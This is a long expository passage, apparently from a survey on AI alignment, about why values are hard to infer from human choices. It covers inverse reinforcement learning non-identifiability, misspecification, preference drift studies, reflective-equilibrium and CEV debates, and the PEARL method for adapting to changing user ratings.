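When an annotator labels a photograph "dog", that label is the answer the network has to learn to give. A preference learner has to infer a shopper's values from her choices alone, though those choices also depend on her beliefs, habits and mistakes. If she takes a jar of decaffeinated coffee off the shelf, she may want decaf, or she may have misread the jar or reached for her usual spot on the shelf out of habit.

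Image annotators make mistakes, just as shoppers do, and audits of ImageNet found some of them. But an auditor can check a label by looking at the photograph again, whereas nobody can look at a shopper's values to see whether the jar they chose matches them.

### One set of choices, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer preferences from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and searches for a policy that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to recover the reward function. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked whether this can work for people, who are not fully rational.

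Their model of a person has two parts. The reward function $R$ records what the person wants, and a planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, with every bias and lapse included. The person's policy is then

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The learner is trying to infer the person's reward function $R$ but observes only their policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has the best possible data, which is complete knowledge of $\pi$, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation.

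Take an invented person, Anna, who always chooses porridge over cake at breakfast and always takes her umbrella when it rains. At least three planner-reward pairs fit her:

| | Rational Anna | Contrary Anna | Indifferent Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for porridge, cake | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Score for umbrella, no umbrella | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| How she chooses | Highest score | Lowest score | By a fixed list, whatever the scores |
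| What she does | Porridge, umbrella | Porridge, umbrella | Porridge, umbrella |

Each pair predicts Anna perfectly, but a machine built to give her what she wants would treat the three Annas differently. It would serve the rational one porridge. It would serve the contrary one cake and hide her umbrella, because every choice she makes for herself loses her a point. Nothing it did would matter to the indifferent one.

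The table could go on for ever, because a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs porridge and umbrella matches Anna's behaviour whatever the reward function is. So her behaviour by itself rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about how much a machine can lose by not knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the machine adopts, there is a reward function by which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

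### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

Results like this one are common in learning theory, and the usual solution is to prefer simple explanations. That preference may also explain why image classifiers succeed. The contrary Anna seems contrived, so one might expect the same preference to rule her out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. If the shortest program for Anna's whole policy is a million characters long, no pair that fits her can be much shorter, because applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy and takes only a few more characters. The rational pair in the table is hardly longer than the policy, since it needs only the policy program, a line that gives one point to whatever the program does, and a line that picks the highest score. The other two pairs also add very little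 to the policy program. All three are therefore close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language, though one could rig a language to make any chosen pair short.

The case of the contrary Anna is worse, because it doesn't depend on how the pairs were built. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so for every pair that fits, the pair with both signs reversed fits too, and costs about two minus signs more. If someone did find the right account of Anna's values, simplicity could not tell it from an account on which she wants the exact opposite.

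The last step in the argument is that the right pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of Anna's wants and failings, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. A fair account has to say how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a bias, which varies between cultures and even within one person. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. People have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for a few thousand years without finding one.

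This conjecture is easier to doubt than the rest. The right pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate Anna's behaviour, since a brain is complicated too. The argument might also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, because a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens. Yet most people still trust simplicity to help there. A possible answer is that the universe may run on a few laws, while there may be no reward function in Anna's head. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a candidate, and it alone is enough to make a machine do the opposite of what it should.

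In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong replies to a reader who thought that simplicity might still favour a physical person competently pursuing good outcomes over one incompetently pursuing bad ones. He argues that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation people choose to make for some purpose, not a fact about the world. The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that behaviour and simplicity don't settle what someone wants, but it leaves open whether something else, such as the workings of their brain, could.

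### Assuming that people mostly choose what they want

In practice, engineers get round the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here $U(c)$ is the expected value of option $c$ to the person, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ says how reliably the person picks the best. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the range: at $\beta = 0$ choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes ever closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two options is better by a point, a person with $\beta = 0.5$ chooses it about 62% of the time, and one with $\beta = 2$ about 88%. (With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry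 model.)

The assumption rules out the wrong Annas, because the contrary one would need a negative $\beta$ and the indifferent one would choose at random. But nothing in Anna's behaviour shows that $\beta$ is positive; the designers assumed it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it is a judgement about what counts as approximately rational, which no observation could establish. Hardly anyone would object to this one, but the rest of the formula is a problem because it treats every mistake as a random slip.

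More observations average out random slips, but not habits or biases. Suppose a smoker values not smoking one point more than smoking, but smokes on 88% of occasions out of habit. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will estimate that he values smoking about two points more than not smoking, and another year of observations would only increase its confidence in that estimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several systematic departures of this kind, including loss aversion, misjudged probabilities and the effect of how a question is framed.

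### How wrong the inferred values can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine whether a small error in the learner's assumptions about the person guarantees a small distance between the true and inferred reward functions. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

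A learner that has the wrong value of $\beta$ gets the scale of the person's preferences wrong but still ranks policies correctly. This guarantee does not extend to the discount rate $\gamma$, the number by which people mark down a reward that arrives one step later. However small the error in $\gamma$, the distance can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

The reason is a kind of bonus that no learner can detect. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ of the world, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Whatever the person gains by arriving somewhere, she pays back on leaving, so over a whole path the additions cancel:

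$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where she starts, so the bonus changes none of her decisions. Now suppose the learner assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ when her true rate is 0.94. Its inferred reward function may include a bonus that cancels at 0.95 but not at 0.94, which leaves $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$ for the state she enters next. $\Phi$ can be any size, and if it is 1,000 for some state, the inferred reward function overrates a move there by 10 points. The learner would still fit her behaviour perfectly. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

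A slightly wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes causes the same failure, and small errors in the observed behaviour can too. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses an option 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01 points, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. It would take a great many observations to tell these opposite preferences apart. Skalse and Abate prove that for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, even an arbitrarily small error in observed behaviour can lead to a nearly reversed ranking.

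The learner also needs to know what the person could have chosen. Someone who eats a stale sandwich at a station may have had nothing else to eat. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic.

The random-label experiments showed that an image classifier gets only slightly worse when slightly more of its labels are wrong. Comparing this result with Skalse and Abate's theorems isn't quite fair, though, because the theorems concern worst cases. They prove that nobody can guarantee a small error, but they don't establish how large the error usually is when real people make the choices. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of the failures might disappear if the learner considered only a restricted set of reward functions that still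 included the true one.

### The best predictor may contain no values

Classifiers are usually chosen by their accuracy on held-out examples. This test can't identify a person's values, since all three accounts of Anna predict every held-out breakfast correctly. In *The artificial intentional stance*, Steiner goes further and explains why he worries that the best predictor of a person may be closer to biology than to values.

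The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for the everyday practice of predicting people by their beliefs and desires. Steiner imagines a machine that should learn that you want to eat a strawberry. A naive designer might have the machine model the world as accurately as possible and then add a rule to treat you as an agent with desires. But the most accurate model may describe the strawberry in terms of biochemistry, while your desire is for something a person can pick up, eat and enjoy. The machine would also have to model the strawberry and the eating in human terms.

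If designers then trained this human-style model for predictive accuracy, it would drift back towards the most accurate description, which it was meant to differ from. Adding candidate models makes this more likely, because a larger set is more likely to include a good mechanical model.

One reply is that a learner with limited computing power might arrive at wants by itself, because predicting people by their wants takes little computation. If you know that a friend wants to catch the 8.15, you can say where she will be at 8.10 without simulating her neurons. Steiner doubts this, because the psychological models that people use have changed over history, and the model that needs the least computation need not be any of them. Armstrong takes a similar view in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*. Explaining people by their feelings is simple for a creature that already has the machinery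 for empathy, just as "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder. For a machine without it, the explanation is more complex than assuming that everyone is rational.

So the learner needs some standard besides accuracy, and Steiner thinks people have to supply it, as information about how they understand one another.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the assumption, made so far, that a reward function would be worth having if the learner could find it. They call preference, in the mathematical sense of an ordering of two options, a "thin" concept because it leaves out why one option is better. People choose for reasons, which they express in "thick" concepts such as honesty, health or beauty that both describe and evaluate a thing.

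The record of a choice often leaves out what made the option attractive, which matters when the learner has to predict preferences about something new. Suppose two people both choose a slow black-and-white film over a comedy, one for the photography and the other because her father loved it. Their recorded choices are identical, so we can't tell from them which of the two would enjoy another slow film. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, contains the fur and ears that make it a picture of a dog.

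A single score also forces comparisons that people may not make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would make the person prefer it, and here it probably wouldn't. A reward function has to rank one option above the other or score them equally. Reward functions also represent promises poorly, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, and the usual formula scores each moment on its own.

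Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative that models a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. This seems closer to how people decide, but it makes the inference harder because the learner has to recover several hidden stages from the same visible choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not reveal enough about the concepts behind them.

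To narrow the possibilities, they suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. A learner should then expect particular kinds of error and give more weight to choices that people made after long thought. This assumption describes the smoker much better than an assumption of random slips does. Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered the idea earlier, thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

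### What people assume about each other

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and they mostly agree about it. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives deliberately obvious examples. Somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Somebody who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Nearly everyone accepts these statements, usually including the person they describe. In *Normative assumptions* he makes the same point about the social security numbers, whose influence on prices almost everyone regards as a bias rather than a human value.

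Armstrong argues that people routinely infer each other's preferences from behaviour because they judge others with much the same mental machinery that they use on themselves. He proposes building in the assumption that one person's view of what another wants is evidence of what the other does want. Nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without this assumption, but he accepts in *Is my result wrong?* that his critics are right once it is in place.

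People label behaviour too, which partly restores the analogy with images. They say "that was a mistake" or "she did it out of spite", much as they label a photograph "dog", and a network can learn from these labels. It would then be learning how people interpret each other, just as a dog classifier learns how people sort pictures.

Armstrong states two of this repair's limits. The shared assumptions work well only in typical situations, and would start to fail for people who had altered their own minds or for beings unlike us. They also differ somewhat between individuals and cultures, so the problem of disagreement between labellers returns. A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* also suggested that what people take to be their goals may only be signals they send each other. If so, everyone could agree on an interpretation and be wrong. Tracing a photograph exposed the shared mistake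 about ImageNet's snake, but it is hard to say what could expose a shared mistake about human motives.

### More data, larger models and richer feedback

More observations of the same kind can't solve the central problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. Real learners have far less information, so more data will improve their predictions, but better predictions won't solve this problem.

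Larger models have a similar problem if they only predict better. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent machine with all the world's video feeds and all of social science, which predicts people perfectly and still concludes that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong", he writes, since that is one of the pairs that fit. But large language models also learn from what people write, and people write constantly about what they want, regret and hold against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that such models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. In that case a larger model does help, because its training text contains the shared assumptions that are missing from behaviour. Steiner, writing at the time of GPT-2, ended his essay by wondering whether one could ask a language model what the human wants. Today's models would give a far better answer than GPT-2,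 but a good answer does not ensure that the system's planning will use it, which is Steiner's other requirement.

Statements about preferences are richer feedback than choices alone, but they help only if the learner assumes that people report their wants more or less honestly. In the planner-reward model, saying "I prefer porridge" is one more action, and the contrary Anna would say it too. Still, assuming honesty is milder than assuming that every choice is nearly optimal, and it is worth doing. If the smoker says that he wishes he could stop, for example, his words conflict with his behaviour, and the learner has some reason to suspect a habit. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data.

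Looking inside a person's head could also help identify her values, but only if we could interpret what we found there. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob, a confident player who could beat her with only one unlikely pair of cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair, and call so that he can enjoy a big win. In that hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Alice's reasoning would distinguish them, because she relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. But to follow that reasoning in her brain, an observer would first have to know which parts of it represent the cards, Bob and winning.

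## Preferences that change with time and reflection

An annotator who labels a photo of a husky "wolf" will usually correct the mistake after a more careful look. The photo is the same both times, so if it is clear and the two answers differ, one of them is wrong. But a person's values can change between answers. Suppose Maria says in March that a spare kidney should go to whoever has waited longest, and in May that it should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. She may have misread the question in March, or been tired in May. She may also have thought about it in April and changed her mind, in which case both answers were right when she gave them.

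The formula for true risk assumes that the probability of each label $Y$, given the input $X$, is the same in training and in use. Maria's preferences can change, so for her this probability depends on the time $t$, written $P_t(Y \mid X)$. A model that predicted her answers perfectly in March can be wrong in May, even about the questions it was trained on. Preference drift is any change in a person's preferences over time, whatever its cause.

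### The same kidney patients a few days later

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people answer the same moral question differently within days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight facts about each: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant, drinking before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

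Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The researchers meant two of these to be easy, two to be hard and two to be in between. In one easy comparison, patient A would gain 15 years of life to B's 10, but B had the advantage on the other seven facts. In both hard comparisons, each patient had the advantage on four facts. In one of them, A had waited longer, could work more, had no convictions and was a healthier weight, while B had more children, would gain more years, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

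For each participant and comparison, the researchers found the more common answer and counted how often the participant departed from it. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest for the easy ones. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their own majority answer about 34% of the time over six presentations, or 38% over ten, so the rate on the least stable comparisons was more than half of what guessing would produce.

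Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's other answers. They called a comparison difficult when the model gave the two patients almost equal scores, placing it near that person's decision boundary. Answers to difficult comparisons were less stable. Answers were also less stable among people who took more of the facts into account, and slightly less stable among people who took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise.

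Less consistent answers on hard comparisons don't by themselves show that people's preferences change, because a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores also predicts them. When two scores differ by only 0.2, the model gives the less likely answer a probability of about 45%. People with fixed values who made occasional random errors would also be least consistent on the hard comparisons.

A separate measure gives better evidence of drift. The researchers fitted a new model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from different sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Their measure of agreement allows for chance:

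$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Stability is agreement corrected for chance, so if two sessions' models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, it is 0.70. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation that was weak (−0.12) but very unlikely to be a coincidence. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't produce this pattern, because they would make neighbouring sessions disagree as much as distant ones.

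### Why the changes are not all noise

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median on both measures:

| | Steadier fitted model | Less steady fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with steadier answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a system should learn from their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought mattered, as people often do when they face an unfamiliar choice, in which case their later answers are the better guide.

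The 55 people whose answers wavered while their fitted models stayed stable kept using many of the facts. The 153 who were unstable on both measures also used many facts, but the importance they gave to each shifted considerably, and they answered faster than the 55. Some may not have formed a view yet, while others may have been judging every case afresh or not paying attention.

Averaging the sessions would correct for a participant's carelessness, but for someone who had reached a new view, it would produce a mixture of old and new that the person never held. The researchers can't tell careless participants from those who changed their minds, because a record of choices doesn't include the reasons for them. They see this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and ask for data on people's reasoning.

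The instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each participant's choices, using the Bradley-Terry approach, and tested it on choices held back from training. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group of 153 than for the group of 147. For GPT-2, an early language model they trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, though GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks in every group.

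Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives the less common answer to a question one time in five, no fixed prediction can be right more than 80% of the time. The more telling result came from training a network on one session and testing it on later ones. For the 153, the error rate rose with the number of comparisons since training in three cases out of four, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. The study lasted little more than a week, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, so it provides little evidence about changes over months or among doctors.

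### Preferences before and after an event

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected a longer record for *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants keep up with users whose lives change. They wanted to know how often an event changes what someone wants. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about two weeks apart, and collected 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, such as those about spicy food, crowds and competition, and predicted their own later ratings. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

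The team had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. By their definition, 17.5% of these changed the person's preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). An event counted if at least two and at most five of the six ratings moved by three points or more. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The figure is 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two, and 6.6% with four.

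These results don't show that the events caused all the changes. The calculation leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed, which could have shown how often ratings move by three points when nothing happens. The kidney study gives good reason to expect some movement anyway. The participants were also unusual, since about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Still, the surveys let participants explain any rating that differed from their own forecast by two points or more, and most preference datasets lack such explanations.

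### What a person would want on reflection

Another way to deal with Maria's two answers is to ask what she would say if she thought the matter through. Her recorded answers would then be like hurried labels on a photograph, and her answer on reflection would be the correct label $Y$. Several philosophical theories support something like this.

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how such thinking works. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the end point of a process of reflecting on our beliefs and revising them. Suppose Maria believes that a criminal record should have no bearing on medical care, then notices that she has just chosen against a patient because of his two convictions. She can give up the principle,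 change her decision, or look for a narrower principle that fits both, and she continues until her beliefs no longer conflict. According to the same entry, any belief can be revised, including the judgements that Rawls treated as "fixed points".

Rawls gave more weight to considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions for these, which are that the person is reasonably well informed, isn't scared or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the result. These conditions could favour either Maria's March answer or her May one, depending on which she gave in better circumstances. A dataset could record some of those circumstances, such as how long she had been answering questions and whether a relative needs a kidney. The stability of her answers wouldn't be a good substitute for this information, since the participants who took longest in the kidney study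 were slightly less consistent.

Ideal-advisor theories imagine a better-informed version of the person. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and fully rational. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

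Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied a similar idea to AI in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online critique, quotes his description of it as what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer developing together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but defeat its purpose. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would first have to learn whole fields of knowledge, not just correct one belief.

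### Whether reflection has a single end point

If Fred learned all that, he might want very different things than he did at the start. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation, would end up empty. It is hard to believe that the scientist's interest was already present in the hunter-gatherer's values.

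The views a person reaches on reflection may also depend on how they got there. In Armstrong's thought experiment about population ethics, the theory a person endorsed depended on how someone introduced the subject. The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar problem for ideal advisors in the 1990s. If the advisor has to know from the inside what many different lives are like, she must experience them in some order, and the early ones may affect how she sees the later ones. Erasing her memory after each life would prevent this, but then she couldn't compare them.

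Even a process of reflection that always ends may end in different places. Two principles might each fit all but one of Maria's judgements, with a different exception for each principle, and she could reasonably settle on either. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Their result concerns different people, but one person might also reach different equilibria depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Maria might also never settle, because each new argument would unsettle her previous conclusion.

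Yudkowsky's formula partly answers this objection, since it covers only cases where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". A machine could consider the arguments in many different orders and act only on the conclusions that nearly all of those orders lead to. Fred would get box B regardless of the order in which he learned things. The machine would get no clear instruction on population ethics, and Armstrong would call what remained unresolved fuzziness.

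It is unclear how much agreement would be left to act on. *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, suggests that people differ less in "near mode", when thinking about concrete and immediate matters, than in "far mode", when thinking about distant or abstract ones. Asking what people would want if they were more like their ideal selves relies on far-mode thinking, so agreement becomes harder to find the further a machine extrapolates. The discussion proposes combining people's present wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. That might preserve more agreement, but it also implies that the order of the steps affects the result.

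Another reply is to let people judge the route, since the formula calls for an extrapolation of the kind they themselves would wish for. Maria might approve of a process in which she heard doctors argue both sides, and object to one that wore her down by repetition. This rules out some bad routes, but her view of what counts as a good one could also change between March and May. A defender of reflective equilibrium could answer instead that the method is meant to help people justify what they believe now, not to reveal a hidden, permanent set of values, and that they can always reopen the question. This is a reasonable philosophical defence, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a fixed correct label.

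The case for following a person's reflective preferences is strongest when the change comes from correcting a factual error, as with the diamond and the milk. In those cases the person would almost certainly agree that the first answer was a mistake. When reflection changes what someone cares about, the replies narrow down the possible end points but often leave several.

### How classifiers keep up with changing labels

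A learner can't put Maria through a hundred courses in moral philosophy, so it has to work with her dated answers. Machine learning has several methods for labels that change. A spam filter needs them, for example, because readers may later want to block messages they once welcomed.

The simplest method is recency weighting, which counts newer examples more. If an example's weight falls by 1% at every step, one from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the newest. A sliding window keeps only the latest examples, such as the last 1,000. Change detection tracks the model's errors and restarts learning when they pass a threshold. Selective forgetting is meant to discard only the outdated parts of the model.

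Keswani and colleagues point out that the right method depends on why a person's answers changed. They mention one technique that gives the latest answers more weight and another that makes training robust to noisy answers. Suppose Maria sees the same comparison ten times, and favours the longest wait the first eight times and the most years of life the last two. If each answer counts half as much as the next one, the last two have 75% of the total weight, and the result is a preference for more years of life. Treating the last two answers as slips gives the opposite result, in line with the 80% majority. The first result is right if she changed her mind, and the second is right if she was tired.

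Recency weighting also fails when the newest statement is out of date. *HorizonBench* tests this with six months of simulated conversations. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. Each test question had five possible answers, one of which matched the old preference if the preference had changed. Li and colleagues tested 25 language models, and the best answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly across the four wrong answers.

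That excess is small, but the problem was clearer in two newer models. The team gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, and the models answered 27% and 58% correctly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. People can infer the change without that sentence. In a separate check of 60 questions, most of the human annotators picked the intended new preference on 87% of them. But a language model had invented both the event and the preference that followed from it, and a real chief executive might still enjoy philosophical questions.

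### Forgetting only what has gone out of date

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for selective forgetting and argues that people usually change only some of their preferences. A user who used to like short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants accurate ones, so a system that forgets everything equally will needlessly have to relearn that the user values accuracy.

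Their system chooses one of several replies from language models, shows it to the user and receives a rating between 0 and 1. It never learns how the user would have rated the others. A small neural network converts the user's details and a reply into 128 numerical features, written $g$, and predicts a rating $\mu$. The system also keeps a matrix $A$ that records how much experience it has with different combinations of features:

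$$A = \lambda I + \sum_t g_t g_t^{\top}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the system's uncertainty about a reply, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets its initial uncertainty. In a simplified case with $\lambda = 1$ and one feature that always equals 1, $A$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 0.1 after 99 ratings. In the standard method every rating adds to $A$, so uncertainty only falls. If the user's taste then changes, the system's uncertainty stays low even though its predictions are now wrong, and it has little reason to try anything else.

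PEARL tracks its recent errors for each user, and the newest error counts for 70% of the running average $\varepsilon$. If a user gives a rating $r$ that is further from the prediction than that average (and the average is above 0.05), the system makes itself less certain about replies with similar features:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow 0.3\,\varepsilon + 0.7\,|r-\mu|, \qquad A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + 0.01\,(r-\mu)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

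A cap stops the uncertainty from rising above its starting level. The system then picks the reply with the highest $\mu + 4\varepsilon\sigma$, so it favours replies with high uncertainty when its recent predictions for that user were wrong.

Suppose the average error in the simplified case was 0.1, and the user gives 0.2 to a reply that the system predicted would score 0.8. The average error rises to 0.45 and $\sigma$ rises from 0.10 to about 0.12. The uncertainty bonus, $4\varepsilon\sigma$, rises from 0.04 to about 0.21, enough to make the system start experimenting again. With 128 features, the extra uncertainty applies mainly to replies that resemble the surprising one. If only five of the 128 directions were out of date, a method that forgot uniformly would need to add roughly 26 times as much total uncertainty to get the same effect in those five, assuming uncertainty had been about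 equal in all directions.

PEARL applies selective forgetting only to its confidence estimates. Its rating-prediction network retrains on the most recent 2,000 ratings, which is an ordinary sliding window.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions, each with four replies whose ratings differed widely. PRISM doesn't record people changing their minds in this way, so the researchers simulated it. After the initial training they inverted all the ratings of some users, which turned each person's favourite reply into their least favourite. These are the average ratings after ten passes through the data, with half the users inverted:

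| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart when errors pass a threshold (best version) | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Retrain and always pick the highest predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Reduce all confidence by 1% at each step | 0.581 |
| Sliding window (best version) | 0.560 |
| Pick at random | 0.542 |
| Never update | 0.541 |

When no ratings were inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and the method that always picks the highest prediction scored 0.684, a difference that could be chance. So in this simulation, selective forgetting helps when tastes change and does little harm when they don't.

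However, the simulation doesn't closely resemble real drift. Inverting all of a user's ratings reverses their whole taste at once. The method was motivated by users who change their mind about, say, length but keep their view of accuracy, and the main test includes no such users. The ten passes also reuse the same interactions, whereas a real user would give each rating once. After the first pass, PEARL was ahead of the highest-prediction method by only 0.004 when half the users had their ratings inverted, which was not statistically significant, and it was behind when a quarter did.

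Another simulated test, which the researchers call natural drift, gradually moves 75% of users from their original ratings to the inverted ones over three passes and then holds them there. PEARL ended at 0.641 and the highest-prediction method at 0.605, but PEARL without selective forgetting reached 0.639. Nearly all of PEARL's advantage in this test therefore came from experimenting more with users whose ratings it had predicted badly.

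### Growth, fatigue or error

Three users might each give 0.2 to a long, detailed reply that PEARL expected them to rate 0.8. One has come to prefer short answers after months of reading long ones. Another is too tired to read four paragraphs tonight. The third has misread the scale and thinks low numbers are good. If PEARL had the same history with all three, it would make the same update for each, because it receives only the error of 0.6.

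Waiting will sometimes help tell these cases apart. The third user may notice the mistake, and the second may rate long replies highly again in the morning. But fatigue can last, as it may have for the kidney participants who relied on fewer and fewer facts, and a new opinion can be short-lived. A change detector can learn how long a change persists, but that is only weak evidence of whether the person would stand by it.

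The system could ask a user why their answers differ. A reply such as "I was tired" or "I've decided I prefer short answers" gives it information that ratings alone don't contain, although people can be wrong about their own reasons. The system could also repeat the question when the user is rested. If the answers still differ, someone has to decide which conditions make an answer count, much as Rawls did when he excluded judgements made by people who were frightened or had something to gain. That decision is harder when the system helped cause the change. Even repeating the question can do this, since a second look may change the user's mind.

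## When the learner changes the preferences it is learning

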